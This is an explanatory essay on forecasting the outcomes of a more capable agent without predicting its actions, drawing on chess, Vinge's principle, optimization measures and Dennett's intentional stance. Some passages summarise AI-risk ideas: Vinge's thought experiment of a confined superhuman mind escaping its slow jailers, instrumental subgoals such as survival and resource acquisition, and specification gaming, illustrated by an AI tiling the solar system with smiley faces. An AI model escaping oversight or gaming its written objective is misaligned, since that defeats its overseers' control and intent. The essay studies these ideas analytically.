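# Predicting what a superhuman agent will achieve without predicting what it will do

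## What does it mean to predict an outcome without predicting the actions?

People can often predict what a capable agent will achieve without predicting the steps it will take. A beginner watching a chess engine that plays far better than any human cannot guess its next move but can be nearly certain that it will win. Such predictions interest AI safety researchers, who want to know in advance what systems more capable than any person would bring about but cannot hope to foresee each choice those systems would make. How far to trust these predictions outside games is an open question that involves philosophy of science, evolutionary biology and the mathematics of chess ratings as well as computer science.

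The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the puzzle in a 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two levels apart. In any given position, he can only guess that either player would make the best move he can find. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes none of his guesses about moves, which raises the question of whether the belief has any content.

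Yudkowsky answers that the prediction is about how the game ends. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G (resigning counts as a move that leads to a lost position). Someone with no opinion about the players would think a win for either equally likely. Someone who thinks Kasparov is better might put 70 percent on a Kasparov win, 25 on a draw and 5 on a win for Mr. G. This forecast is vague because each class contains an enormous number of positions, but an enormous number of positions would also count against it. A single loss would not refute the 70 percent figure, but a run of games could, so the person who holds this belief risks being wrong in a way that someone with no opinion does not.

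In the post's second example, which involves no opponent, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You have no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but before you got in you were already confident that you would reach the airport. If your friend had lived in another district, the turns would have been different, but you would still have predicted that you would arrive there.

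Yudkowsky contrasts this with two more familiar ways of predicting. One can forecast the positions of the planets precisely by starting from where they are now and computing forward step by step. Sometimes a formula makes it possible to skip the steps. For example, if a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes. But the coin rule also gives the right face at any minute in between, such as minute 37, whereas the passenger's model predicts only where the drive will end and does not even take the starting point as an input.

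### What the forecast rests on

The passenger does need to know that their friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan well enough to drive across a city, and knows this particular city. More generally, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal, how competent the agent is, and whether that competence applies in its environment.

In a follow-up post, *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky describes an agent's goals as a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes that allows ties. For example, A < B ~ C < D ~ E describes an agent that likes D and E best and equally well, and likes A least. An observer who thinks this agent is capable assigns more probability to D and E, and the more capable the observer thinks it is, the more probability they shift toward those outcomes. If a powerful enemy opposes the agent, the observer can expect only that a capable agent will lose less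 badly than a poor one. Without knowing the ordering, the observer can't tell which outcomes to consider more likely. A spectator who knows that Kasparov is playing, but not which color, can't predict whether White or Black will win, which is different from predicting a draw.

Competence is easy to confuse with fit. Suppose your friend plans well but arrived in the city yesterday and has no map. Your friend's goal and skill are the same as before, but you would be wise to leave earlier. Yudkowsky points out that fit is a relation between the driver and the city, and that the passenger can believe in it without knowing anything about the city's streets.

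A forecast also has to account for the agent's resources. One reader of *Aiming at the Target* asked how Yudkowsky's account distinguishes intelligence from power, since being rich or well connected also helps people steer events. A reply in the same discussion suggested holding resources equal. If two programs have the same hardware and tools, the stronger optimizer will get more done. This makes the comparison clear, but it helps less in forecasting what a real agent will achieve, which depends on the resources it can get as well as how clever it is. Chess forecasters don't have this problem, because the rules give both sides the same pieces.

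We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it even when no intelligence is involved. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. Another reader's explanation of how this differs from predicting that Kasparov will win at chess seems right. The chances of a bounce to the left or right at each bumper are enough to work out where the pinball ends up, without considering any purpose. A weak player's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his win, because they leave out that he is trying to win. The next section examines this difference by imagining a player who draws moves at random from those same probabilities.

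We can predict an outcome without predicting the actions when a system chooses its actions to produce that outcome and is able to do so. Any control system works this way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict that the room will stay at about 20°C, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. Similarly, we can predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker chess player without predicting his moves, because he chooses moves that help him win, and his record against other masters shows that he is good at choosing them.

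I find no way around that last point, one might say on the commenter's behalf, and it has an awkward consequence.

If we predict an agent's success from its track record, we need some other basis for a forecast when the agent has no record, as with a new kind of system in a field where nothing like it has worked before.

Yudkowsky thought "intelligence" too limited a word for what these cases share, and preferred "optimization process", which includes natural selection. An optimizer, in this sense, is any process that steers the world toward a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points, and an agent is an optimizer that chooses actions. A gas spreading through a box is not an optimizer, because spread-out arrangements make up nearly all the arrangements the gas could have. Some readers wanted to count it, since its end state is equally easy to foresee, but one commenter replied that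 being 99.9999 percent sure of a class that contains 99.9999 percent of all states amounts to knowing nothing.

### Where the idea came from

William James made this observation in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. His end is fixed and his path can change without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they arrive depends on accidents. James also saw "the fixed end, the varying means" in a frog under an inverted jar of water, which explores until it finds its way down and around the rim, while air bubbles stay trapped.

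The bubbles also dispose of the pinball. Their end looked predictable only because nothing blocked the way.

James reported that physiologists of his time would change an animal's machinery and see whether the useful result persisted. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred that the spinal cord had intelligence. James declined to judge whether that inference was justified, but he did take the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of mind.

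In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose without reference to a mind. They called behavior purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They argued that a person who lifts a glass of water to drink selects a purpose, not a movement, and gives no orders to particular muscles. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully by this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion has no final condition to reach. The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the distance between where it is and where it should be controls the correction. Purposeful behavior can still be incompetent. The paper also describes how a machine whose corrections are too strong overshoots by more each time and misses, much as a patient with a damaged cerebellum spills the water on the way to the mouth.

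The paper grew out of a failed attempt to predict the paths of aircraft. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was to extrapolate from an aircraft's track to the place where a shell should meet it. The work led Wiener to think about systems that close the gap between a present state and an intended one. This is a more convenient starting point for forecasting than James's, because we can bet on a chess engine without first deciding whether it has a mind.

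The interest in agents cleverer than the forecaster comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. None of the earlier writers was concerned with them. Vinge wrote the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high-school senior, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). In it, surgery and a link to a government database make a chimpanzee as intelligent as a human. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to receive such an amplification. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. An author can invent a character who is stronger or richer than the author, but to write down what a much more intelligent character would think of, the author would have to think of it first.

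In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", and in the interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003) he told Blaschke that the world after superhuman minds arrive is unknowable to people living before it. Yet Vinge made a confident forecast about such minds in the 1993 essay. To argue against confining them, he asked the reader to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the reader would find a way out over some years of the reader's own time, though he named no method and his argument did not require one.

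Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gave Vinge's name to a position more moderate than his bleaker statements. Vinge's principle is the claim that you cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in a domain, because if you could, you would be as capable there yourself. For example, if you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind, in which you are unsure of a more capable agent's actions but fairly sure of their result. Arbital expressly rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

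An agent can be hard to predict because it is bad at what it does, so unpredictable actions do not imply skill. One reader of *Aiming at the Target* remarked that Kasparov would have more trouble predicting an amateur's moves than the amateur would have predicting his, because Kasparov knows that the amateur will eventually leave a piece undefended but cannot know when.

### Three kinds of forecast

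So far the forecaster has known what the agent wants and predicted that the agent will get it, as in "Kasparov will win" or "the car will reach the airport". This report calls such a prediction a success forecast. It may fail if any of the three conditions already described doesn't hold, and a forecaster can often check them separately.

People also make forecasts about agents whose goals they do not know. Suppose you see a stranger setting off on a long drive. You cannot say where the car will end up, but you can guess that the driver will stop for fuel. Stopping for fuel is an instrumental subgoal, something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. A subgoal forecast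 applies that claim to a particular agent or group of agents. It is a case of what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "pattern prediction", which forecasts the kind of event rather than the particular event. Vinge's prisoner is an early example of a subgoal forecast. Vinge predicted that the confined mind would get out without saying what it would want, and his argument works only if getting out serves most of the things it might want.

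Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. An explorer who found hard metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could recognize a good way of moving energy around, and infer a capable designer, without knowing what the energy was for. This inference is plausible, but the explorer makes it after seeing the finished machine. Predicting beforehand that an unknown designer will build something that gathers energy is a stronger claim. The forecaster doesn't know the designer's goal, as they would when predicting success, so they have to assume which goals agents are likely to have and what those goals require. Much of the dispute about instrumental convergence is over that assumption.

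A loophole forecast starts from a written objective, such as the score that a training process rewards. The forecaster suspects that the objective differs somewhere from what its designer wanted, and expects a strong optimizer to find the difference. The result is usually called specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Yudkowsky gave an early example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where an AI trained to make humans smile ends up with a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The forecaster can predict that the AI will score highly and the designer will be disappointed without predicting the smiley faces.

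In one respect this is still a forecast of success, but at the objective as written rather than as intended, and it fails if the system is not aiming at the written objective. But it does not require an agent more capable than the forecaster. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a program can surprise people by searching a part of the solution space that they find hard to explore, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing something unexpected fit that description.

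## How can one be unsure of every move and sure of the result?

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down how likely you think each legal move is. Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. If you think Deep Blue has a 20 percent chance of making a certain knight move, RandomBlue makes it 20 percent of the time. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves at every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your prediction about who will win must depend on something that your probabilities for single moves leave out.

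Yudkowsky made the argument earlier, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with himself as the predictor and Kasparov as the player. The randomized Kasparov picks each move with the probability Yudkowsky assigns to Kasparov choosing it. Yudkowsky expected this player to play worse than he does. He always plays the move he thinks best, while the randomized player makes that move only occasionally, because Yudkowsky is never very confident that Kasparov would choose it.

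Someone who can't predict an opponent's moves can still give them well-calibrated probabilities. If there are 37 legal moves and they give each a 1 in 37 chance, they are perfectly calibrated, because the opponent will play exactly one of them. Calibration of this sort takes little skill. A better predictor has more discrimination, the ability to tell likely moves from unlikely ones. Similarly, someone who claims 90 percent confidence on a quiz and gets nine out of ten answers right knows more than someone who claims 80 percent and gets eight, though both are calibrated.

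### Forty turns in numbers

Take a simplified game in which Deep Blue moves 40 times. At each turn you can narrow its options to five moves that look equally likely. One of the five loses, but you can't tell which.

Any particular sequence of 40 moves then has a probability of (1/5)^40, or about 10^-28, so you have almost no chance of naming the sequence in advance. RandomBlue picks the losing move a fifth of the time, so it avoids all 40 losing moves with probability 0.8^40, about 0.00013, or one game in 7,500. Even if you could punish only half of its losing moves, it would survive just 1.5 percent of games. Deep Blue can identify the losing move and hardly ever plays it. About 10^24 sequences avoid every losing move, and you are nearly sure that Deep Blue will follow one of them.

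This looks like a contradiction. Normally we can multiply the probabilities of successive moves to get the probability of a whole game, then add up the probabilities of the games Deep Blue wins to get its chance of winning. With your move probabilities, that sum is 0.00013 for both programs.

But you can't do the sum, because you don't know which games are wins. Suppose that on one turn there are five moves, A to E, and one of them loses, but you have no idea which. You give each move a 20 percent chance for both Deep Blue and RandomBlue, even though you are sure Deep Blue will avoid the losing one. Yet the chance of playing the losing move is close to zero for Deep Blue and 20 percent for RandomBlue. If you worked out that C loses, you would give C zero and the others 25 percent each, and a RandomBlue that used those new figures would be as safe as Deep Blue.

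The rules of chess and the position on the board determine that C loses. The only reason you don't know this is that you cannot calculate far enough ahead. A logically omniscient person would know everything that follows from what they already know. According to both Yudkowsky and Arbital, the puzzle can arise only because we are not logically omniscient.

The gap between the two programs shrinks as the predictor improves. If 5 percent of your probability fell on losing moves, RandomBlue would survive 13 percent of games, and at 1 percent it would survive 67 percent. One reader of Yudkowsky's post expected that a player randomizing over Kasparov's probabilities for his own moves would be extremely strong. Someone who had solved chess would lose nothing by randomizing. Another reader suspected that a randomized player is weak because it switches between plans. A third replied that most chess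 engines of the time also kept no plan between moves, yet could compete with the top players.

### Why a surprise counts for one player and against the other

Suppose Deep Blue puts its queen where you can take it. Before it moved, you thought there was a 5 percent chance that this sacrifice was sound. You also thought Deep Blue would play it 90 percent of the time if it were sound and 0.1 percent of the time if it were not. So you gave the move a probability of about 4.6 percent. After you see it, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that it is sound to about 98 percent, and you should expect to lose sooner than you had thought.

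RandomBlue also plays the sacrifice 4.6 percent of the time, but it does so whether or not the move is sound. Its choice is therefore no evidence about the move's quality, and you remain 95 percent sure that it has given up its queen for nothing.

Arbital explains the difference by how Deep Blue chooses its moves. If Deep Blue plays a move you didn't expect, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one you expected. The move you expected may have been worse than you thought, but a move that seemed unlikely and still beat all the others was probably much better than you thought.

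This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Deep Blue plays unsound sacrifices only one time in a thousand. If it played them one time in twenty, the same surprising move would be about equally likely to be sound or unsound. A surprising move is good evidence of a strong plan only if you already have reason to trust the player.

Deep Blue's programmers had reason to expect it to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and that the search was aimed at winning. Outsiders have to rely mostly on results, which can mislead. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a blog post by XiXiDu, compares "intelligence" to "magic" because both words seem to explain an AI's success but predict nothing. One reader replied that "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" is informative because it rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. That seems right,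 but luck can be hard to rule out. Another reader pointed out that one in sixteen equally matched generals would win four even battles in a row by chance.

### How much better than you, and by how many bits

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program meets this definition for an ordinary person. If you think it has made a mistake, you are almost certainly wrong. A grandmaster with hours to study the position has less reason to defer to it.

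If an AI is efficient relative to you, you can estimate a lower bound on what it will achieve without knowing which plan it will use. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and somebody predicts that it will use a plan that yields a million. You can see another plan that yields two million. The AI may not use your plan, since it may find a better one. But it won't use the first plan unless yours has a flaw or the first is better than it looks.

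Arbital denies that corporations are efficient in this sense. A company's share price often jumps when the company corrects a mistake that many investors had recognized for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive.

A commenter on the same page objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. An AI could be better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and still matter a great deal. The person who replied conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. In chess, for example, an engine can make a few moves that a grandmaster would improve on and still win nearly every game.

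Efficiency compares an agent with an observer. Yudkowsky also proposed a measure that compares what an agent achieves with what chance would produce. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least that good, the optimization power in bits is

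log₂(N / n).

For example, if only one of a padlock's 1,024 combinations opens it, someone who opens it has exerted 10 bits of optimization. If two combinations work, the figure is 9 bits.

Singling out one sequence of forty moves from the 5^40 that look possible would take about 93 bits. Staying within the 4^40 sequences that avoid every losing move takes 40 × log₂(5/4), or about 13 bits, if all the safe sequences are treated as equally good. Someone who is certain that Deep Blue will avoid losing therefore has about 13 bits of information about its moves and would need another 80 to predict the exact sequence.

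These figures depend on what we count as possible. If we counted 37 legal moves at each turn, of which the same four were safe, Deep Blue's success would come to about 128 bits, even though it played no better. One reader complained that the measure mostly reflects the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the optimizer made. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, makes the choice of what to count explicit by requiring a default distribution, such as what you would expect if the agent did nothing.

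Another reader found a problem with using the number of bits as evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising at random, but it is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. So a forecaster should compare how likely the outcome is with an optimizer and without one.

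### Pinballs and thermostats

The RandomBlue test also works on systems that do not play chess. You replace each of the system's actions with a random draw from the probabilities you gave its possible actions, then check whether you still expect the same result.

You can be unsure of every bounce a pinball will take and still be sure that it will end at the bottom. Suppose a simplified machine has 12 rows of pins, and you give the ball even odds of falling to the left or right of each pin it meets. It can take 4,096 paths, all of which end at the bottom. A ball that obeyed a coin toss at every pin would end there too, so what you knew about the steps was enough to predict the result. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* observed that if someone blocked the hole, you would change your forecast by thinking about where the paths now lead.

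The thermostat is a harder case. A commenter on the same post thought that control systems made the puzzle ordinary, and another replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point. The test supports the first commenter more than that reply suggests. Suppose you can't see the weather or the room, and you think the heating is on 40 percent of the time on winter evenings. A randomized thermostat would turn it on 40 percent of the time whether the evening was mild or bitter, so you would no longer expect the room to stay at 20°C. The real thermostat, like Deep Blue, responds to something you don't know, and your probabilities for its actions don't include that response.

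You can be unsure of a system's actions and sure of the result whenever its actions depend on facts you lack, even if the system is no cleverer than you are. With a thermostat, the missing fact is the temperature. If you could read the thermometer, you could predict exactly when the thermostat would switch on, and the randomized version would behave just like the real one. In chess, you can already see the whole board, but that isn't enough to predict the moves. You would also have to think better, which is much harder than getting a thermometer.

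Yudkowsky suggests that describing a system by its goal is useful when we can disturb the system enough to ruin our predictions of its steps but not our prediction of where it ends up. For example, opening a window changes when a thermostat turns on the heat, but not the temperature we expect the room to reach. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads predicts no more than saying that it always does.

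### Attempts to justify such beliefs

Standard probability theory can't tell us when such confidence is reasonable, because it doesn't allow for ignorance of what follows from things you already know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and you haven't done the calculation. Thinking longer can help only with the digit. Yet the laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would already have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

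Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a belief of 50 percent. Very roughly, they count reasoning as good if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently earns unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a finite amount. They give an algorithm that meets this condition and prove results about the beliefs it forms. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm eventually assigns a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a particular one is a 7. If a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, the algorithm learns this, often long before it could run the program to check.

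Being unsure of the output but sure of the range it will fall in is close to the chess forecaster's position. The algorithm shows that such a state of mind can be reasonable, but not how confident anyone should be about Deep Blue's next game, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical.

An AI system that must decide whether to build a more capable successor faces a related problem. In *Vingean Reflection*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) point out that Vinge's principle applies to this system too, so it can't approve each of its successor's actions in advance and has to reason about them in general terms. They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not capture this kind of reasoning. They review an alternative in which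 the agent relies on formal proofs. For instance, it might accept a successor if it could prove that every action the successor takes will meet some standard, without knowing what those actions are.

This approach runs into a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes it, a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems to be sound. An agent that insisted on such a proof would have to build successors that trusted less mathematics than it did. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, and sketches conditions under which an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. But in its simplest theorem the agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to trust a later self that it can't predict. Another theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time,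 but assumes that those choices are already well coordinated. Demski and colleagues say that neither result is satisfying. For now, confidence in a chess engine rests on its design and record rather than on a theorem.

### Where Vinge's principle holds

The argument for Vinge's principle is sound, but it only rules out exact prediction in every position, which leaves room for a lot of partial prediction. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, could still guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move. He was less sure that Kasparov would keep his queen out of danger, since Kasparov might have a reason to sacrifice it.

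In a talk at the University at Buffalo, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2024) described a model that gives a probability to every legal chess move. It uses the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and an estimate of the player's skill. The model is consistent with Vinge's principle because its move values come from programs stronger than the human players it predicts. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan reported that an expanded version fit the data 5 to 50 times more sharply but gave almost no probability to some moves that people had played.

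Partly predicting a player's moves also does not give you a proportional share of its strength. In the forty-turn game, you put 80 percent of your probability on safe moves every turn, yet a player that chose its moves according to your probabilities almost always lost.

You can also predict Deep Blue exactly by running it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the programmers cannot predict its moves "without machine aid". A commenter asked whether a person with enough paper could carry out the whole computation by hand, and whether Deep Blue was then really better at chess than we are. With a time limit, it plainly is. If an engine uses no randomness, a copy with the same settings and thinking time should give you its next move in any position you choose. The copy also lets you play as well as the engine, so it doesn't refute the reasoning behind the principle, but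 "unpredictable" is too strong a word for a program that its developers can test. They still can't use a copy to foresee a whole game unless they also know what the opponent will do.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as an impossibility result, but any such result needs an exception for simple domains. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains, where we can't find perfect play, and gives tic-tac-toe as an example that isn't rich. Most adults who have played a few games know how to avoid losing, and a computer has no superhuman strategy to surprise them with. They still may not know which of several equally good moves it will choose. This exception holds only within the rules of the game. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that beating a human at tic-tac-toe is a richer problem,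 because a human can be bribed or distracted.

A domain can be difficult without being rich. Some problems, such as guessing a long random password, have one good solution and no clues that lead toward it, because a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it came. A more capable agent may do no better than we would on such a problem, so we should not expect it to succeed on the strength of its ability alone.

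Whether a player is unpredictable thus depends on who is watching. *Vingean Agency* (Demski, 2022) bases a notion of agency on this. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't work out her plan, so he can best narrow his expectations by asking what would serve her goals. He has little need to track her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese to the left. As Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, he can start to predict her errors. Once he can predict everything she does, she is no longer an agent in this sense. Demski knows how ants find the food in the house, but most of the time still finds it easier to assume that they simply find it.

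A reader asked why this is a problem, since any abstraction becomes unnecessary to someone who can compute all the details. For example, you can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of the gases or by tracking every molecule, and density remains a good concept even though the second method doesn't need it. Demski replied that the standard theory of rational choice makes no empirical predictions and says nothing about optimization, although the two should be closely connected. Its theorems describe an agent from the viewpoint of someone who can already predict all its decisions. Demski suspects that this is why the theory is disconnected from optimization, much as we could not make sense of entropy in physics if we left out uncertainty.

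## How do we know what an agent is trying to achieve?

Bob could anticipate Alice in Demski's example only because he already knew that she wanted cheese. A chess spectator knows from the rules what both players are trying to achieve. Outside games, an observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from how it has behaved or how it came to exist, and may get it wrong.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

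In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and described three ways, or stances, to predict its moves. From the physical stance, you would use the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. This would work in principle, but it takes far too much calculation. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, you would assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow the steps of its program. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

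Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already so complicated that even their designers could not predict their moves from how the programs worked. That left the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will act rationally on them. You look for the best move in the position and expect the computer to make it. Dennett did not require the computer to have real beliefs, since you make the same predictions whether or not you call its stored information "beliefs".

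Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but requires more assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and a prediction from the intentional stance can also fail because the program plays badly. Dennett added that you may be mistaken about the computer's goals or information, that several moves may be equally good, and that you may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. This last point is the core of Vinge's principle, and Dennett made it more than twenty years before Vinge's 1993 essay.

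To use the intentional stance, you need some idea of the system's goals. Dennett's rule in *True Believers* (1981) is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For people, the list starts with things like survival, food and comfort. In the 1971 paper, he applied similar reasoning to unknown creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection shaped them, an observer can assume they mostly respond to common dangers and opportunities in ways that help them survive and reproduce. So the rule works when you know what process shaped the system and what that process tends to favor. For an AI system, the process is training, and it is much less clear which goals training produces.

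You can easily attribute a goal to something without being able to predict anything new about it, as with the coin that "wants" to land heads. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room, which you could describe as wanting above all to stay where it is. You would correctly predict that it won't move, but you already knew that and chose the desire to fit.

### What the Martian misses

The intentional stance predicts some things better than others. Dennett admitted that you can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, though you might be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. He counted this imprecision as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details still holds when they change.

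The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers, and talk of our beliefs and goals might seem useful only to creatures who are bad at physics. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could predict each movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone, but a different person making quite different movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians didn't see what all these movements have in common, Dennett argued, they would miss a fact about the world.

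Dennett then put a Martian and a human in a prediction contest. They overhear a woman on the telephone learning that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how hard the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's prediction, like the airport passenger's, does not depend on what happens along the way.

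Ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to say more exactly what the Martian misses. He used pictures of 900 dots, each black or white, arranged as five black bars with some random errors. You can always send a copy by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the bars are perfect, one short sentence is enough. If there are errors, you can send the sentence and a list of exceptions. When 1 percent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list takes about 73 bits. When 25 percent are wrong, it takes about 730. At 50 percent it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing.

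Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. A goal can be a real pattern in this sense even if the agent sometimes acts against it. Dennett argued that you can make money betting on an imperfect pattern if you expect a certain rate of errors and choose your odds accordingly, whereas nobody has managed to make money this way with astrology.

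Predicting a system from its goals can take vastly less computation than predicting it from its parts. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle about ten trillion of them could form a chess computer. Someone who didn't know what the cells were doing could still predict them perfectly by applying the rule to each one, over and over. Someone who recognized the chess computer could instead predict roughly what would come next by thinking about good chess moves. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it.

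If a goal has compactly described what an agent does, you have grounds to bet on further results of the same kind. But two different descriptions can both fit the agent's behavior this well. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who explain the behavior of a woman called Ella by somewhat different sets of beliefs and desires. Their predictions usually agree, and when they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that would let either improve. Both make money betting on their predictions, yet they might disagree about whether Ella will take her own life. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. A good record of predicting an agent's ordinary behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how it will make a rare and important decision.

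### Working backward from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' theorem to find the likely goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a stranger is driving either to the airport or to the beach, and you think both are equally likely. At the first junction, turning left is quicker for the airport and turning right is quicker for the beach. If drivers take the quicker turn 90 percent of the time, a left turn makes the airport 90 percent likely. A second left turn at a similar junction raises that to about 99 percent. When Baker and colleagues showed people a simple figure moving around obstacles toward one of several possible goals, people's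 guesses about its goal closely followed this kind of calculation.

The calculation assumes that the driver is going somewhere. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) also allows for the possibility that a system has no goal. It uses Bayes' theorem to compare descriptions in which the system pursues a goal, with occasional random mistakes, against descriptions in which it is "just a device" that responds to its inputs. Simpler goals have a higher prior probability. A lectern should be classified as a device, because the rule that it stays put is simpler than an explanation based on goals.

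A system can also be goal-directed to a greater or lesser degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured this by how much better you can predict a system's actions if you assume it has a certain goal than if you guess at random. For a single choice among k actions, the measure is the average of

log p(action) − log(1/k),

where p(action) is the probability that the best-fitting model of an agent with that goal gives to the action the system took. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how reliably the agent pursues the goal, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

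The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 percent, and its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

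You can read the score as evidence. Each run multiplies the odds that the mouse is after the cheese, rather than moving at random, by about 1.2 on average. If you started at even odds, ten runs would typically bring you to about 7 to 1. Larger problems, with more choices, can provide much more evidence.

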